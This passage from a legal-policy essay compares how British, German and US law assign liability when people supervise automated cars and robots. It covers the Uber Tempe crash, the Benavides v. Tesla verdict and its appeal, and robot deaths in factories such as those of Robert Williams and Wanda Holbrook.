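The 2024 Act also creates the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the car and in a position to control it but isn't driving. She doesn't commit an offence if the car speeds, jumps a light or drives dangerously. Suppose she is reading a book on the motorway when the car approaches roadworks that it isn't authorised to handle. The process would go like this:

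1. The car issues a transition demand, which tells her to take control within a set period. She must be able to perceive it, even if she has a disability.
2. The car keeps driving safely and legally during that period, and she keeps her immunity.
3. If she takes over, she is an ordinary driver again. If the car had already put her in a bad position, she isn't guilty of an offence that results from it unless her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.
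4. If she doesn't take over, the car alerts her again when the period ends, and she loses her immunity. The car must still deal safely with her failure to respond.
5. If the car breaks that last requirement, for example by swerving into another lane, she isn't guilty of an offence that results from the swerve.

The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, but the regulations must aim for a period long enough for her to prepare to take control and then take it. This period is roughly what the warehouse minder lacked.

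But she may have trouble proving her case. In a criminal trial, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. She will probably need the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. The fifth step is easier because she only needs enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The immunity covers only the way the car is driven. A user-in-charge still counts as a driver for other purposes, so she can't legally be drunk. She also loses the immunity if she leaves the car parked illegally, or deliberately interferes with its equipment so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. Under Part 2 of the Act, she commits a crime if she switches on the system when a careful user would see that the car's condition made that dangerous. The warehouse minder who sent out a robot with a cracked camera made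 the same kind of mistake.

Safety drivers like those in London get no such protection. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle isn't travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", and the government can authorise only vehicles that can travel safely without such monitoring. The immunity therefore protects only people who are allowed to look away, although those who must watch all the time may have less warning before a crash.

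Most of this isn't in force yet. The government's online edition of the Act, updated to June 2026, marks the whole system of authorisation and licensing as prospective. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and consultation on a draft closed only in September. According to the pilot guidance, the Act will be fully in force from late 2027. The rules on passenger permits took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. New limits on marketing take effect on 7 January 2027, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons. They seem intended to stop companies from selling driver assistance as self-driving.

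### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for the harm that its operation causes, whether a person or a machine was driving. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, usually its owner. The main exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, and a court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault. The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally capped at €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function was in use. To recover more, victims have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

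A cyclist hit by a supervised robotaxi in Berlin would therefore have the same claim against the keeper as one hit by an ordinary taxi or a driverless one. She can also claim directly from the vehicle's insurer. She doesn't have to wait while the keeper, the manufacturer and the safety driver dispute how to divide the liability, because they can do that afterwards. This avoids the problem that the London cyclist faces.

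The person at the wheel is more exposed to legal liability than a British user-in-charge. Under a 2017 amendment, someone who switches on a highly automated driving function remains the driver even when she isn't steering. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car asks her to, or when she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist.

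If heavy snow covered the car's sensors during a journey and the car didn't detect it, a British user-in-charge who received no transition demand would keep her immunity. A German driver could be at fault for ignoring the snow. The German rule gives the driver a reason to help when the car's warning system has failed, but a court may decide in hindsight that the danger was obvious. If somebody sues her, she has to prove she wasn't at fault. The German Act requires the car to record each change of control and each request to take over, and these records may help her.

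A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be human but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example, it can stop and suggest a manoeuvre, and she decides whether to approve it. She must also switch off the automated function if the car signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it has stopped in a safe state. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must put itself in a safe state.

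These duties suit the supervisor's position better than a general duty to prevent accidents. The car has to alert her, and most of her work begins when it has already stopped or asked for help. She isn't legally the driver, so she doesn't have to disprove fault as a driver does, but she can still be liable for her own carelessness. The keeper must make sure that somebody performs the role and must insure that person. However, the Act doesn't limit how many vehicles one supervisor can look after, so a company could still give her too many.

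### California, Florida and the federal bills

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states mostly decide who counts as the driver and who pays after a crash. California's Vehicle Code defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. A safety driver in a test car is therefore its operator, and must monitor the car and be able to take over immediately.

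Police had nobody to ticket when the driver's seat was empty. Since July 2026, they have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operating company. According to the National Law Review, officers can do this for any traffic violation committed while the automated system is engaged, such as an illegal U-turn or passing a stopped school bus. The state considers these notices when it makes permit decisions, so a company that receives many of them risks losing its right to operate. Companies must also run an emergency hotline and be able to move vehicles out of an area within two minutes of a police request.

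California has no equivalent of the British insurer rule or the German keeper rule. A victim there generally has to prove negligence or a defect before anyone pays. Companies need about $5 million of insurance to test driverless cars, which makes it likely that a successful claimant gets her money but doesn't help her prove her claim. A human supervisor gives her another person to accuse of negligence.

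A 2019 Florida law instead makes the automated driving system itself the operator while it is engaged, whether or not a person is in the car. This protects passengers from being treated as the driver. But a system can't pay a fine or lose a licence, and the provision doesn't name a company to answer in its place. Britain's 2024 Act avoids this problem by requiring every automated car to have a registered company that answers for it.

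Florida's rule does not necessarily prevent a victim from suing the company, because it treats the system as the operator only for the purposes of the traffic code. Florida's courts have also long held car owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with their permission. A victim could argue that this includes software, but a court would first have to decide what it means for software to be negligent. The traffic rule also applies "unless the context otherwise requires", so a safety driver could still be treated as the operator.

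Congress hasn't settled any of this. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit detailed arguments that their vehicles are safe, and would override conflicting state bans on manufacturing. It passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11, but was still before the full committee when the National Law Review described it in the spring. It would neither create new liability rules nor protect compliant manufacturers from lawsuits. A Senate bill from December 2025, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses more on limiting where automated vehicles can operate. If the House bill became law in that form, a driverless car could be legal in every state, but the company's responsibility for a traffic offence would still vary by state.

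All four places still treat the driver of a Level 2 car as an ordinary driver, so the table covers more advanced systems and test cars.

| Regime | Who answers for a traffic offence by a driverless car | Who pays a victim | What changes when a supervisor must watch the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain now | Possibly the company running the pilot | The insurer, if the car is listed | The supervisor answers as the driver, and the victim has to prove carelessness or a defect |
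| Great Britain under the 2024 Act | The authorised self-driving entity, unless the licensed operator was the sole cause | The insurer | The car can't be authorised to drive itself, so the supervisor has no immunity |
| Germany | The keeper and the technical supervisor, for breaches of their own duties | The keeper or its insurer, up to a limit | The victim's claim stays the same, but a supervisor at the wheel answers as the driver |
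| California | The manufacturer or operating company, through a notice that can affect its permit | Whoever the victim can prove was negligent or sold a defective car | The person in the driver's seat is the legal operator, though police can still send the company a notice |
| Florida | The automated system, on paper | Whoever the victim can prove was negligent or sold a defective car | Usually nothing on paper, though a court might treat the supervisor as the operator |

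## Court cases after crashes of supervised cars

In March 2018, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could get themselves to safety after a failure. Uber didn't have to do this because it kept a person in the driver's seat. That month, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

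Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez. The federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

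| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; predicts that she will stay put or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
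| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software took so long to recognise the danger because it erased its record of where Herzberg had been each time it changed her label, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

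Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not if it would merely make the crash less severe. People wrote these rules, so this isn't the kind of case Matthias had in mind, in which nobody could have known what the machine would do.

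Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, restaged the crash on a test track, where an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

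Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at work messages on a second phone.

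An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 243 feet from the point of impact, just as Herzberg entered the lane next to it. At 44 mph it needed about 70 feet to stop, so a driver watching the road had roughly 2.7 seconds to see her and start braking. The NTSB gives 1.9 seconds because it subtracts the whole braking time from the time to impact, although a car covers less ground while braking than at a steady speed. By the time Vasquez looked up, the car was probably too close to stop even if she had braked at once.

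### What the NTSB found about Uber

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then fitted a tablet that made the recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the spare staff to run more cars. Vasquez worked alone from October 2017.

Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. So Uber knew that drivers were using phones, and it could have found out how many. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the footage of Vasquez. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

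The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's light regulation of testing. It also called long spells of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely because it rarely fails. This ranking of causes influenced the public account of the crash, but the NTSB doesn't decide legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, including any by Herzberg's family.

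Uber settled with the victim's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported, and no court has decided what share of the fault belonged to the company.

### The decision not to charge Uber

The county prosecutor's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen, because the video of the crash probably didn't show it accurately. (The video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, while a police officer who later drove the route at night could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away.)

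Once Polk cleared Uber, the conflict of interest was gone, so she sent the case back to Phoenix for a decision on whether to charge anyone else. This meant that no single office had to decide how to divide the blame between the company and its employee. Phoenix prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

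In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer asked for six months' unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second person, and that a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

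Both of them had a point. Unlike the warehouse minder with a second and a half, Vasquez had more than enough time to brake if she had been looking, so she isn't a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but she didn't need to. The harder question is whether a person can keep watching a road where almost nothing goes wrong, on a loop she had already covered 73 times in a self-driving car. Her employer had much more control over that than she did. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered that question, and nobody had to settle which phone she was looking at.

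### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a car that anybody could buy, unlike Vasquez, who was paid to supervise an experimental one. In December 2019 he was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise, in a Tesla Model S near Los Angeles. The car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

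Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a driver who was using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation, and he later had to pay about $23,000 in restitution.

Riad was easy to identify as the responsible person, because someone driving a Level 2 car is legally its driver. It is less clear how well he was supervising the car. A Tesla engineer testified at an early hearing that the sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, but the data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. At the time, Tesla's cars checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing their hands on the wheel, so Riad could have passed the check without looking at the road.

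At a trial, the driver's lawyers might have argued that a car that counts a hand resting on the wheel as supervision encourages people to stop supervising. Prosecutors might have answered that every driver knows what a red light means. The plea ended the case before a jury could consider either argument. Prosecutors didn't charge Tesla or anyone who worked there.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami did hear a version of that argument. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

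McGee settled with the victims, so Tesla was the only defendant. According to Marquette University Law School, Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which a driver suing the company had been drinking, and *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car. That probably helped the plaintiffs, because a driver who ignores the manual can expect less sympathy than a bystander who never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

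The plaintiffs said that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways, which Tesla set out in order to dispute them in Tesla (2025), a motion to overturn the verdict:

- Drivers could switch it on where it wasn't suitable, including on Card Sound Road.
- It checked for a hand on the wheel instead of checking whether the driver was looking at the road.
- Its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was off the road.

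They also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. McGee conceded that the manual said not to use Autopilot on city streets and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. Tesla argued that this made him the sole cause of the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom disagreed. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she ruled before the trial that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the warning claim go ahead partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual displayed on the car's touchscreen. She threw out claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

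On this view, what a supervisor believes about a machine is partly the manufacturer's doing. If Tesla led McGee to think that the car would stop for him, it contributed to his failure to supervise it. Tesla's answer was that it had told him the opposite and he hadn't read it. There was also evidence that the car had noticed more than he had. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case, says that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian. (The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding crash data, which it denied.)

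In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

### How the damages add up

Newspapers have put the verdict at both $243 million and $329 million. The difference comes from comparative fault. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, which makes $129 million. Tesla owes 33% of each sum:

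- Benavides Leon's family: 0.33 × $59 million = $19.47 million
- Angulo: 0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million

Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million in compensatory damages comes to $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so that amount isn't reduced to 33%. The total is $242.57 million, and the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the same figures for each plaintiff. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives $329 million, but that adds the $200 million to the full $129 million, and Tesla was never ordered to pay that much.

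Under Florida's approach, injured people bear the risk that a supervisor can't pay. The victims can't collect McGee's 67% share, worth $86.43 million, from Tesla, so they will get only what he paid towards it in his settlement. Under the EU's new product liability rules, they could claim the whole $129 million from the manufacturer, which could then pursue the driver.

Because of punitive damages, Tesla owes almost twice the victims' total losses, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault. But punitive damages are hard to rely on to make up for a small share of fault, because plaintiffs must prove much worse conduct than selling a defective product.

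### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported on 9 November that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict. The appeal remains pending.

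Tesla mainly argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla told the trial court that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was accelerating. It also said that the plaintiffs' experts were speculating, and that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars or about other Autopilot crashes.

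According to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, the victims reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash.

The fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator is a good answer to the complaint about emergency braking, because an automatic brake that overruled a driver's foot could cause crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that a Texas driver who drove into a family's home also overrode Autopilot this way. The accelerator is a weaker answer to the complaint about where Autopilot could operate. If the software had blocked Autopilot on that road, McGee would have been steering and might not have looked for his phone. Nobody can prove that, though, and people drop their phones in ordinary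 cars too. Nobody can prove that better attention checks would have prevented the crash either, but Tesla's own account gives that complaint some support. It says McGee had one hand on the wheel while he searched with the other, so a system that checked only for hands could have counted him as supervising.

Both sides have also argued about how the verdict will affect safety. Tesla says that almost any safety feature will embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that verdicts like this one will lead manufacturers to drop such features. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar point to the appeals court (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build better products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't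 Hurt Innovation*). Neither side's supporters are neutral. As in the economic models, much depends on whether a manufacturer can avoid liability by building a better system. A manufacturer that has to pay however careful it was may raise its prices or withdraw the feature.

The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Tesla says that Florida law allows them only for a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and that in 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected them on nearly identical evidence in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case over another Autopilot death. Federal courts must follow state law on this question, so the Eleventh Circuit will have to decide how similar the two cases are.

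Tesla also argues that a Florida statute caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. According to Electrek (2026), the company has also pointed to a pre-trial agreement that it says imposes the same limit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The cap's effect depends on which compensatory figure the court triples. Three times Tesla's own $42.57 million is $127.71 million, but three times the victims' full losses is $387 million, which would leave the $200 million punitive award unchanged. If the cap argument fails, Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of its compensatory damages.

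| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| The court finds that Tesla isn't liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The appeals court could also order a new trial. Separately, Tesla asked the trial judge to cut the victims' total compensatory damages from $129 million to at most $69 million, which would reduce Tesla's share to about $23 million.

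### Settlements

About two months before the jury decided, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Stocktwits' *From $60M To $243M Penalty*, and the victims' lawyers then asked for their fees from that date.

Tesla has settled other cases. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a motorway barrier in California. In September 2025, a few weeks after the Miami verdict, it settled with the family of Jovani Maldonado, a fifteen-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot ran into his father's pickup truck. The terms of both settlements are confidential.

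A settlement can be the best result for a family because it pays them without years of appeals. But no court then decides whether Autopilot was defective or how to divide the fault between the driver and the company, so the next family has no finding to cite. Evidence that the company handed over may also stay private. A company can choose which cases to settle, so those that reach a jury may be the ones in which the driver behaved worst and the company expects to win. If so, a 33% share for Tesla could understate what juries would have assigned it in the cases it settled, but nobody outside those negotiations can tell.

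### Criminal and civil outcomes on the four tests

Prosecutors had no difficulty finding someone to charge in either criminal case. Both times they charged the person in the driving seat and nobody at Uber or Tesla. Tesla was a defendant in the Miami case only because the victims chose to sue it, which they might not have done if McGee had been rich enough to pay all the damages.

The supervisors' actions were also much easier to prove than the companies'. Uber's own camera filmed Vasquez looking down, and McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. The case against Tesla took more than four years from filing to verdict and needed expert witnesses on how the car should have worked. The victims had a lower standard of proof to meet, since a civil jury needs to find a defect only more likely than not. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but they never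 had to do so against Vasquez or Riad, because both accepted convictions.

The civil result is more convincing than the criminal ones as a judgment of what the driver deserved. Comparative fault let the jury hold McGee mainly responsible and still find that Tesla had contributed. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty and can consider an employer's failings only at sentencing, which may partly explain why Vasquez and Riad received lenient sentences. Vasquez's guilt doesn't show that Uber was innocent, but with only one conviction it is easy to read the case that way.

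The biggest difference between the cases is who bore the burden. Probation for Vasquez couldn't compensate Herzberg's family or make test cars safer. When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in its cars, installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It made these changes under pressure from the crash itself, the NTSB's investigation and Arizona's suspension of its testing, 21 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Tesla, similarly, strengthened its attention warnings in a December 2023 recall of about two million cars, which followed a federal investigation and came well before the Miami verdict. Damages can at least reach a company that is able to redesign its cars, although Tesla hasn't had to accept this judgment yet.

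Three cases can't show how often supervisors take the blame, because prosecutors, victims and companies all choose which crashes end up in court. All three cases are American and concern crashes in 2018 and 2019, when the technology was much less capable. They also don't show what would have happened without a supervisor. If Uber's car had been empty, Polk might have examined the company more closely, or prosecutors might have charged nobody.

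None of the three supervisors was doing the job properly. Vasquez and McGee were looking down, and Riad went through a red light without braking. Each could have prevented a death by watching the road, so the courts never had to decide how to treat a safety driver who was watching but had too little time to stop.

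## Injury cases from factories, operating theatres and aircraft

Factories, hospitals and airlines used programmed machines under human supervision long before anyone tested a driverless taxi. Some of the people involved in their accidents were trying to do their jobs properly, unlike the drivers in the Uber and Tesla cases.

### Robert Williams

In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed to the third level of an automated storage system. He was investigating a malfunction, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), or fetching a part because the robot was too slow, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A one-ton transfer vehicle that moved castings on and off the shelves hit him from behind and killed him. The machine kept working, and nobody found him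 for half an hour, as Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*.

Williams's estate sued Litton Systems, which built the storage system. His family argued that Litton had designed the system badly, given it no warning noise and failed to warn workers of the dangers. The jury took two and a half hours to find Litton liable and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting fault, then tried to recover the money from Ford.

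Litton said that Ford had promised to train its staff on the system and to keep them out unless the lockout was on, but had let Williams in untrained with the lockout off. (Lockout means cutting a machine's power and securing it so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside.) In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that even if this was true, Ford owed Litton nothing. A company that was itself at fault could reclaim damages from the victim's employer only if the employer had expressly agreed to this. A promise to take precautions did not count as such an agreement.

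The Court of Appeals had explained in a footnote that the two companies owed Williams separate duties. A manufacturer must not sell defective products, and an employer must supervise and instruct people who work around dangerous machines. Litton paid damages for breaking its duty. No court decided whether Ford had broken its duty, and the case gave nobody a way to make Ford pay if it had. Michigan Courts (2022) shows the state's judges still applying the same rule on reclaiming damages.

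### Why injured workers sue the robot's maker

Ford was safe from the lawsuit because of workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme that American states adopted in the early twentieth century. It pays injured employees' medical costs and part of their wages, and usually stops them from suing their employer, even a very careless one. In Michigan the main exception is for an employer who injures someone deliberately. The payments don't cover pain, so a badly hurt worker or a bereaved family has good reason to sue someone else, usually the robot's manufacturer or the firm that installed it.

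Suppose a worker loses $1 million, a jury finds the employer 60% at fault and the installer 40%, and workers' compensation has already paid $125,000. When Williams died, an installer in Michigan could have had to pay the whole $1 million. Since 1996 each defendant there has generally paid only its own share, and juries can assign a share to an employer that can't be sued. The installer would owe $400,000, and the employer's insurer could reclaim much of its $125,000 from that. The worker would end up with about $400,000, and the employer would have paid the least despite being most at fault.

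Employers have other reasons to be careful. A company with many claims usually pays higher premiums, and safety inspectors can fine it. But supervision in a factory is mostly the employer's job, and a court can't examine the employer as a defendant.

### Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook maintained robots at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan company that makes car parts. In July 2015 she climbed over a wall into one section of an assembly line for trailer hitches. The safe way in was to press a button that switched off that section's robots and raised the walls around it, wait for a green light, and then lock the door open. She did none of this, according to Alexander and Stegmaier, two lawyers who advise companies on liability. According to her husband's complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, a robot from another section came in carrying a hitch assembly and crushed her head against one already in place.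 The robot was moving as its programmers had intended.

The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, found that lockout wasn't in use when Holbrook went in, and fined her employer, Ventra, $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. Ventra paid compensation until April 2016, then stopped, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her job. It settled for $125,000, as Judge Hala Jarbou recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Ventra's argument was risky, because an employer that escapes the compensation system may also lose the system's protection from lawsuits.

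Her husband, William Holbrook, sued six other companies in March 2017. One robot maker got out of the case in August 2019, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) reports that the robot maker's engineer had visited the site and found none of the company's robots near the accident. By 2021 the only defendants left were Prodomax, which had designed, built and installed the line, and Flex-N-Gate, Ventra's parent company.

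Flex-N-Gate argued that it wasn't liable either way. If it was a separate company from Ventra, it wasn't responsible for what Ventra's staff did, and if the two were really one company, compensation law protected both. Jarbou rejected this in November 2020 because William Holbrook had found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees had helped to test and set up the equipment. In September 2021, however, the court decided that the line's programming was part of a product. In Michigan that ruled out ordinary negligence claims, and Flex-N-Gate was neither the product's maker nor its seller. The decision therefore freed a company that had allegedly taken part in the testing, even though treating programming as part of a product may sound like a victory for people hurt by bad software.

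Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line. The court held that misuse blocks a claim only if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and Prodomax had fitted rising walls because it expected people to climb over. Training workers to follow the procedure wasn't enough. The claim survived, but the court didn't decide whether the programming was defective. Soon after the accident, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any section's door would power down all the robots. That change might not have saved Holbrook, because she had gone over a wall.

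In 2025 Peter Hinterdobler sued Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million, alleging that a robot arm he was helping to take apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, swung loose and knocked him unconscious. His claim against Tesla depends partly on whether workers' compensation law treats the company as his employer.

### How often robots hurt workers

Layne's study for NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, is the best count of robot-related deaths in the US. She searched the official census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it struck the person. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed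 in place, so these figures are a poor guide to mobile robots.

Injuries are much more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims costing over $8.3 million. About 85% involved only medical care or no more than a week off work, and a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, such as hurting one's back while loading a robot. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, which is encouraging, but the state scheme covers only about two thirds of Ohio's workers and lets some employers insure themselves. Suresh and colleagues also cite 77 robot incidents reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022 that led to severe injuries. In South Korea, 369 accidents injured operators over about a decade, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

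Investigators mostly blame these injuries on people's access to a live machine. After a robot killed a worker in 1984, CDC (1985) noted that the barrier was probably better at preventing accidental than deliberate entry, and that nobody seemed to have noticed the danger of being pinned between the back of the robot and a fixed pole. CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier.

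Records of robot accidents still lack detail. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* reports that injury databases lack details of how the accidents happened. After a robot crushed a sanitation worker in Wisconsin in 2025, official statements called it an accident and gave few other details, according to Gabel, a trade journalist. Factory supervision also differs from the warehouse minder's because the person who knows the robot best is often the one it injures. If she dies, her employer and the manufacturer may be the only ones left to explain what she was doing.

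### Surgeons who control every movement

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, traditionally does nothing by itself. The surgeon sits at a console near the patient, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the body and moves hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy her movements on a smaller scale. Her role is more like a driver's than that of someone minding warehouse robots, so if an instrument cuts an artery, lawyers will ask whether her movements caused the cut.

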